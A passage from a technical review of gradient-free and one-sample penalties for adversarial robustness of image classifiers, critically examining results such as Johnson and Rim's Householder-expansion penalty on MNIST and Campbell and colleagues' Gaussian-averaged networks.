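These discriminator results are not evidence of adversarial robustness. The generator learns by following the discriminator's gradient. If the discriminator separates real from generated samples too sharply, that gradient stops being useful and training can collapse. Reducing the typical slope around real samples can prevent this even if a few directions stay steep, but an attacker needs only one such direction at one image.

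The generator learns to fool the discriminator, but its samples need not stay within a small distance of a particular real image. Lin and colleagues and Li and colleagues measured the quality of the generated images and videos, but neither group tested whether small adversarial changes could reverse the discriminator's classification.

R1 also penalises the gradient of the discriminator's raw score, not of a cross-entropy loss. Scaling up that score therefore raises the penalty, whereas a classifier can lower its cross-entropy gradient penalty by scaling up its logits.

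### Direct evidence for the one-sample penalty as a defence

A brief search of preprints found no study that trains a classifier with the one-sample loss-difference penalty and then tests it with strong attacks. The search was too narrow to rule one out, and it did not cover related methods that penalise changes in a classifier's predictions under random noise.

Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020) describe one of the closest methods with attack results in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*. As in *Adversarial Boot Camp*, they wanted a network that behaves like an average over Gaussian noise. To get one, they repeatedly retrained the classifier to match its own previous outputs while penalising its Jacobian. For each image they drew ten random sets of output weights, and for each set they took a finite difference along the gradient of the weighted sum rather than along a random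 input direction.

They attacked the networks with 20 steps each of PGD and DDN, an attack that adjusts the direction and size of the perturbation separately. The table gives the median Euclidean distance to the adversarial images that each attack found. SmoothAdv combines randomised smoothing with adversarial training.

| Method | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DDN | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
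| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.77 | 0.54 | 2.29 | 1.03 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.74 | 0.45 | 2.68 | 1.21 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.77 | 0.48 | 3.56 | 1.15 |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty increased the median distance by only about 9% under either attack, and retraining took five times as long as training the original network. On ImageNet, the distance more than doubled under PGD but rose by only 20% under DDN. DDN found closer adversarial images for every network in the table, so the PGD figures overstate robustness.

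Even the DDN figures may be too high. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average distance of 0.57 under DDN, while Finlay and Oberman, combining four attacks, measured 0.12 for theirs. The networks differed, but a gap this large suggests that Campbell and colleagues missed many closer adversarial images.

Like the one-sample method, a method by Alexander Ororbia and colleagues penalises a change in the loss. As Varga and colleagues describe it, the method searches for an adversarial version of each training image and penalises the difference between the two images' losses. This improved robustness. The method finds each perturbation by attacking the network, whereas the one-sample method draws it at random.

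## Choosing sensitive directions without an input gradient

A penalty can also take its directions from the network's activations, which every forward pass already computes. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) trained an MNIST classifier this way, without randomly perturbing the image or differentiating with respect to it. They also tested how much adversarial perturbations depend on the directions they identified.

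### Writing a ReLU as a reflection

Their method uses the low-rank Householder expansion, which Rim, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *A Stability Analysis of Neural Networks*, derived to study a tsunami-forecasting network. Let z be the list of values entering a ReLU layer. The layer sets the negative values to zero, which is the same as averaging z with its absolute value:

ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2

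Let v contain the negative entries of z, with zeros elsewhere, scaled to length 1. The matrix I − 2vvᵀ, called a Householder reflection, reverses the part of z that lies along v. This flips exactly the negative entries, so it turns z into |z|, and therefore

ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z

For example, if z = (3, −1, −2), then v = (0, −1, −2)/√5 and vvᵀz = (0, −1, −2). Subtracting this from z leaves (3, 0, 0).

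Leaving out the biases, a network with L weight matrices becomes

f(x) = W_L (I − v_{L−1}v_{L−1}ᵀ) W_{L−1} ⋯ (I − v₁v₁ᵀ) W₁ x

Multiplying this out gives 2^(L−1) terms. One is the product of all the weight matrices, which is the same for every image. Each of the others contains at least one vvᵀ, so it responds to the input along a single direction. Many terms share a direction, and there are only L − 1 directions in total:

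ψ_ℓ = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ ⋯ W_ℓᵀ v_ℓ

The vectors v_ℓ depend on the image, so each image has its own set of directions.

Johnson and Rim's network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, with three ReLU layers between them. It also has two max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. They rewrote these using max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), which adds two ReLU layers for each pooling layer. The network then has seven ReLU layers, so the method finds seven directions in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images.

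These directions are not necessarily the most sensitive ones. To analyse small perturbations, Rim and colleagues hold v fixed and describe the resulting linear map as accurate to first order. That is generally true only if no layer has more than one inactive unit. In the example, suppose z changes slightly to (3, −0.8, −2.1). The ReLU output is still (3, 0, 0), because the ReLU blocks each inactive unit. The map with v fixed removes only one combination of the inactive units, so it gives (3, 0.2, −0.1).

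Finding the input directions doesn't save much computation either. Computing ψ_ℓ involves multiplying by the transposed weight matrices, as backpropagation does, but without blocking the inactive units.

### The penalty

Johnson and Rim first describe a penalty on the loss at images moved along the sensitive directions. The version they trained never evaluates a perturbed image. It uses a vector of logit changes for each ReLU layer instead, which apart from biases is

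φ_ℓ = W_L ⋯ W_{ℓ+1} (ReLU(z_ℓ) − z_ℓ)

This is how much the ReLU at layer ℓ would change the logits if all later layers were linear. For each training update, the software does the following:

1. An ordinary forward pass computes the logits f(x) and the difference between the output and input of each ReLU layer.
2. The software passes each difference through the remaining layers, without their activations, to get φ_ℓ.
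3. It draws one random number γ between −1 and 1.
4. For each layer, it adds γφ_ℓ to the logits and computes the cross-entropy between the result and the network's own prediction for the clean image. The sum over the seven layers is the penalty R.
5. It adds λR to the ordinary loss and backpropagates to the parameters.

Before each backward pass, the software sets λ to 0.01 times the ordinary loss divided by R, so the penalty term equals 1% of the ordinary loss. It must treat λ as a constant, because otherwise R would cancel out of the penalty term.

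Training shrank the φ vectors by a factor of about 100. But R is only loosely connected to input sensitivity, because it doesn't contain the input directions ψ_ℓ. R also falls when the network becomes more confident, because even if every φ_ℓ were zero, R would still be seven times the cross-entropy between the network's output and its own prediction. As with the gradient penalty, a low R is not enough to show that a network is robust.

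### Removing the identified directions from an attack

To test the directions, Johnson and Rim attacked an ordinarily trained network that had 99.48% clean accuracy. They set the l2 budget as a fraction of each image's Euclidean length, which is about 9.2 on MNIST, so a relative budget of 0.1 allows a perturbation of length about 0.92. At this budget, AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% of the test images.

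They then removed the part of each perturbation that lay in the image's seven-dimensional subspace, and the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing the part in a random seven-dimensional subspace instead reduced it only to 25.42% (the median of five trials, which ranged from 25.34% to 25.45%).

A random subspace of this size contains on average 7/784, or 0.9%, of a perturbation's squared length, so removing it shortens the perturbation by less than half a per cent. The identified subspace must contain much more. Johnson and Rim do not mention restoring the perturbations to their original length, so some of the fall in success may come from shortening them. Judging by AutoAttack's results at other budgets, shortening them by 30% could explain the whole fall, but the subspace would then have to contain about half of their squared length, more than 50 times the share in a random subspace.

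Rim and colleagues did restore the length in an earlier test on the tsunami network, which has 92,160 input values. A PGD perturbation with 0.5% of the input's length changed one forecast by 36%. The part of the perturbation inside the identified subspace, rescaled to the same length, changed the forecast by 34%. The paper gives the change from the rescaled remainder as 3% in one place and 8% in another.

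Adding the directions to an image one at a time was a weak attack. Johnson and Rim report a success rate of 7.79%, compared with a median of 1.88% for random vectors, but they used perturbations up to three times as long as the AutoAttack budget allowed. Within that budget, the single directions succeeded on only 0.64% of images. The 7.79% is the sum of the rates at six perturbation lengths, so it may count some images more than once.

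Two further tests would help show how special the subspace is. The first would remove only the component along the input gradient g from each perturbation v. To first order, the loss increases by g·v, so this would cancel the whole increase. The second would run a new attack restricted to the remaining 777 dimensions. The projection test shows that the perturbations AutoAttack found relied on the identified subspace, but an attacker who avoided it might find other perturbations that work.

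*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reports that, with perturbations of length 5, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled a fully connected MNIST network and 15 fooled a convolutional one. The paper also proves that at most 1/α² perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient g. A cosine of 0.15 allows 44 directions, so a single steep gradient can produce many perpendicular adversarial perturbations if the perturbation budget is large enough. The number of adversarial directions depends on that budget, and seven is only the number of ReLU layers in Johnson and Rim's network.

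### What the test implies for random probes

The projection test shows that, on a trained network, a few random directions contain little of what an attacker uses. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) reports that the success rate of l2 PGD attacks restricted to random m-dimensional subspaces follows the √(d/m) rule that Fawzi and colleagues derived for distances. By this rule, an attack restricted to seven random dimensions of an MNIST image needs about 10.6 times the budget of an unrestricted attack.

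A penalty based on random directions could still work, because training can average out much of the noise over many steps. Johnson and Rim used random subspaces to change attacks on a finished network, but they did not train a network with random probes.

In the tsunami experiments, white noise, which is independent at each time step, had little effect on the forecasts. Brownian noise, which drifts gradually over time, had a much larger effect. One Brownian sample, scaled to 5% of the input's length, changed a forecast by 24%. The change was only 3% after Rim and colleagues removed the sample's component in the identified subspace. A penalty could use similarly structured noise to sample sensitive directions more often. Its average would then be gᵀΣg instead of ‖g‖², where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. This penalty would do little to reduce sensitivity in directions where the noise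 is small, so an attacker could still use those directions.

### Training results

Johnson and Rim compared their penalty with PGD adversarial training that used 3 or 40 steps and a relative l2 budget of 0.075. For their own method, they kept the network with the best validation accuracy from 25 random initialisations. The table gives accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack.

| Relative l2 budget | Ordinary training | Householder penalty | PGD training, 3 steps | PGD training, 40 steps |
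|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.48 | 99.53 | 99.43 | 99.46 |
| 0.004 | 99.42 | 99.40 | 99.31 | 99.36 |
| 0.012 | 99.10 | 99.20 | 99.17 | 99.16 |
| 0.020 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
| 0.050 | 95.47 | 97.50 | 97.93 | 98.10 |
| 0.100 | 71.47 | 88.47 | 92.75 | 93.69 |
| 0.150 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |

The penalty matched 3-step training up to a budget of 0.02 and 40-step training up to 0.012. This is weak evidence of robustness, because such small attacks rarely fool even an undefended network. At 0.012, the undefended network was only 0.10 percentage points behind the penalised one, or ten images out of 10,000. At 0.004, the undefended network did better than all three defended networks.

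The results at larger budgets are better evidence that the penalty works. At a budget of 0.1, it raised accuracy by 17.0 points, compared with 21.3 for 3-step training and 22.2 for 40-step training. The gap was wider under l-infinity attacks, which none of the networks had trained against. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, accuracy was 70.05% with the penalty and 88.67% with 40-step training. Johnson and Rim give no results for the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 per pixel, where they say the defended networks are no longer usefully accurate.

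They attribute the weaker results at larger budgets to the expansion being local, since a large perturbation switches many units on or off and the directions computed at the clean image no longer apply. This is plausible, but the expansion is not exact for small perturbations either, so its approximation error could contribute too.

An epoch took 12.7 seconds with the penalty and about 5.4 with ordinary training. Each PGD step added about 2.65 seconds, so the penalty added about as much time as 2.8 steps. Training with the penalty was 8.7 times faster than training with 40 PGD steps. But 3-step PGD training took only slightly longer than the penalty, at about 13.4 seconds per epoch, and was the better defence at every listed perturbation budget from 0.025 upwards.

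### Checks for gradient masking

AutoAttack was much stronger than Johnson and Rim's PGD attack. PGD succeeded on only 9.79% of images against the ordinary network at a budget of 0.1, even with 20 runs of 1,000 steps each. That is about a third of AutoAttack's rate. AutoAttack also includes an attack that uses no gradients, so its results are reasonable evidence against gradient masking.

Johnson and Rim also tested transferred attacks at a budget of 0.075. The penalised network had 94.94% accuracy when AutoAttack targeted it directly, 97.28% on images made to attack a second penalised network, and 98.47% on images made to attack the ordinary one. Direct attacks should work best when there is no masking, as they did here. But by default, AutoAttack leaves an image unchanged if it cannot fool its target network. If they used the default output, only about 11% of the images made against the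 ordinary network were altered, which makes this a weak test.

### Comparison with a one-sample Gaussian penalty

Johnson and Rim consider their main finding to be that adversarial training can work without input gradients. They say that all earlier methods without an inner search differentiated with respect to the input. However, *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016) had already penalised differences between a network's outputs on a clean image and on a copy with Gaussian noise, which requires no input gradient. That method was meant for ordinary image distortions. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018), which combined it with noise at test time, explicitly does not claim that stability training alone gives adversarial robustness.

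The one-sample Gaussian penalty also avoids input gradients. It differs from the Householder penalty in several ways:

| | Householder penalty | One Gaussian draw |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | One forward pass, one partial pass per ReLU layer, and a backward pass through all of them | Two forward and two backward |
| Time compared with ordinary training | 2.35 times, measured on MNIST | About twice, judging by the number of passes |
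| Random numbers | One per update | One per input value for each image |
| Bias as an estimate of ‖g‖² | Not an estimate of ‖g‖² | Shrinks with the step size σ |
| Source of random error | The scale γ | The direction z |

The Householder penalty avoids the noise of choosing a random direction in a high-dimensional space. But its approximation error does not average out during training, and the penalty has no step size that developers could reduce to shrink the error.

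*Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) compares random and chosen directions for a penalty on changes in a classifier's predictions. Random directions penalise the sum of the eigenvalues of a curvature matrix, while a direction found with an input gradient penalises the largest eigenvalue. With ten classes, at most nine of these eigenvalues are nonzero, so the sum is at most nine times the largest. Random directions also add variance, which makes training less stable. This noise can grow by much more than a factor of nine as images get larger.

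The Householder penalty requires much more computation in larger networks, because it needs a partial pass for every ReLU layer. In a network with 49 ReLU layers that take equal time, the partial passes would add up to about 25 full forward passes, with a similar amount of extra work in the backward pass. The Gaussian penalty would need only four passes in total.

Johnson and Rim ran all their training experiments on MNIST with one small feedforward network. The expansion also works with leaky ReLU, but not directly with the smooth activations common in recent architectures. Johnson and Rim suggest extending it to attention layers but did not test this. Their method provides no certificate (a guaranteed minimum distance to an adversarial image).

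Larger images may need more directions too. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) used 9,024 principal components of gradient vectors as a baseline subspace for attacks. It used the same subspace for every image, whereas the Householder directions change with each image, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

Johnson and Rim did not compare their method with a Gaussian penalty or an exact gradient penalty. The exact penalty would be an especially useful comparison because it takes only four passes and has no sampling noise.
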